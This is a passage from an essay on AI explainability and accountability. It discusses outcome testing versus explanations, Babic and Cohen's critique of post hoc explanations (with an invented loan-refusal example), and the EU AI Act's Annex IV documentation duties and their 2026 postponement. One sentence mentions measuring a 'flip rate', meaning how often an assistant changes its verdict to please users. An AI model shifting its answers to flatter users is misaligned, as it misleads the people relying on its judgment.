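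Defenders of the incompleteness argument can reply that someone still has to choose which outcome to measure. Kim and Doshi-Velez point out that all their methods of holding a system to account depend on people having already defined safety or fairness. A trial that counts heart attacks and deaths leaves out muscle pain, cost and whether patients had a say in their treatment. It also takes years, and the developers may change the model several times before it ends. They are likely to measure a quicker substitute, such as LDL after three months, which brings back the original gap. An explanation might prompt a doctor to ask about adherence before any patient is harmed.

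This reply shows that explanations can be useful, but not that they usually are. In the experiments described earlier, people often missed a flaw that an explanation made visible. Obermeyer and colleagues found one of the most important known flaws by comparing outcomes, without explaining any individual prediction.

The objection is also right that once someone has stated the requirement, it is better to measure whether the assistant meets it than to read explanations of its answers. For example, the flip rate shows how often the assistant changes its verdict to please users. Explanations may also add very little where people agree on the outcome, can measure it in real use, and see mistakes quickly, as in sorting mail.

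### Explanations that do not give the real reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue against a growing consensus among governments and academics that the law should require AI systems to be explainable. A Canadian bill of 2022, for example, would have entitled people significantly affected by an automated decision to "the reasons or principal factors" behind it. Babic and Cohen argue that current post hoc methods often cannot supply these, because the explanations are not unique, are not sincere and come after the fact.

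In an invented example, a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a black-box model's output. One explanation method fits a simple model to the bank's decisions about similar applicants and identifies income as the decisive factor. Another method fits the same decisions equally well but identifies debt as decisive. Neither explanation necessarily matches what the black box computed, which might have depended mainly on her address. If she pays off her debts because of the second explanation, the bank may refuse her again.

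She also cannot tell whether she has been wronged. Babic and Cohen note that blame usually depends on why someone acted, which a plausible reason constructed afterwards does not establish. They prefer models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. They accept that this sometimes means giving up accuracy, and they want lawmakers to face that choice openly. Rudin considers this trade-off rarer than people think.

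Their criticism is strongest when the person who receives the explanation cannot check it, as with an applicant who gets it in a letter. An inspector can treat the explanation as a lead. If it attributes the decision to income, she can change the income in a few hundred applications, keep everything else the same and see whether the decisions change. If the explanation is wrong, she loses some time. The danger is that she finds it convincing and skips the test, or that it leads her to overlook the address. A law that gives applicants an explanation would therefore protect them better if it also gave someone the access and the duty to check it.

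### What the EU requires providers to write down

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market, to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Several items bear directly on mismatched objectives and trade-offs:

- "what the system is designed to optimise for", and how relevant its various parameters are
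- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
- why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, and accuracy for the specific groups on which people will use the system
- signed and dated test reports, and a plan for monitoring the system after release

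The duty to record trade-offs covers only those in how the provider met the Act's own requirements. A choice between LDL reduction and adherence might instead belong under the system's objective or its main design choices. The annex does not require a Pareto front or a record of the options the provider rejected. It also does not explicitly require the weights on different goals, although the item on parameters might cover them.

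The provider of the cholesterol system would have to state that the system maximises the fall in LDL among patients who take their treatment, then defend that as a measure of performance. A reviewer might well ask about the patients who stop. But a provider who had never thought of adherence could honestly complete every item without mentioning it, since the annex requires only foreseeable outcomes.

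Much then depends on who reads the file. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out two procedures. The provider either examines its own documentation or has it examined by a notified body, an outside organisation designated for the purpose. The notified body can demand further tests, run its own and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. Under the amended Act, the systems that such bodies can be designated to assess are regulated products and, among stand-alone uses, only biometric systems. A company that sells software for hiring or credit decisions will therefore normally review its own file.

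The 2026 amendment left the wording of Annex IV unchanged but postponed the duty to comply with it. For stand-alone systems, that duty had been due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date would apply to the cholesterol system if it counted as a medical device. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

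Small companies can use a simplified form of the documentation. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment extends this option to companies that have fewer than 750 employees and stay within certain financial limits.

The requirements apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool that went on sale in 2026, and the Act would not require anyone to document what the tool optimises for unless its design changed significantly.
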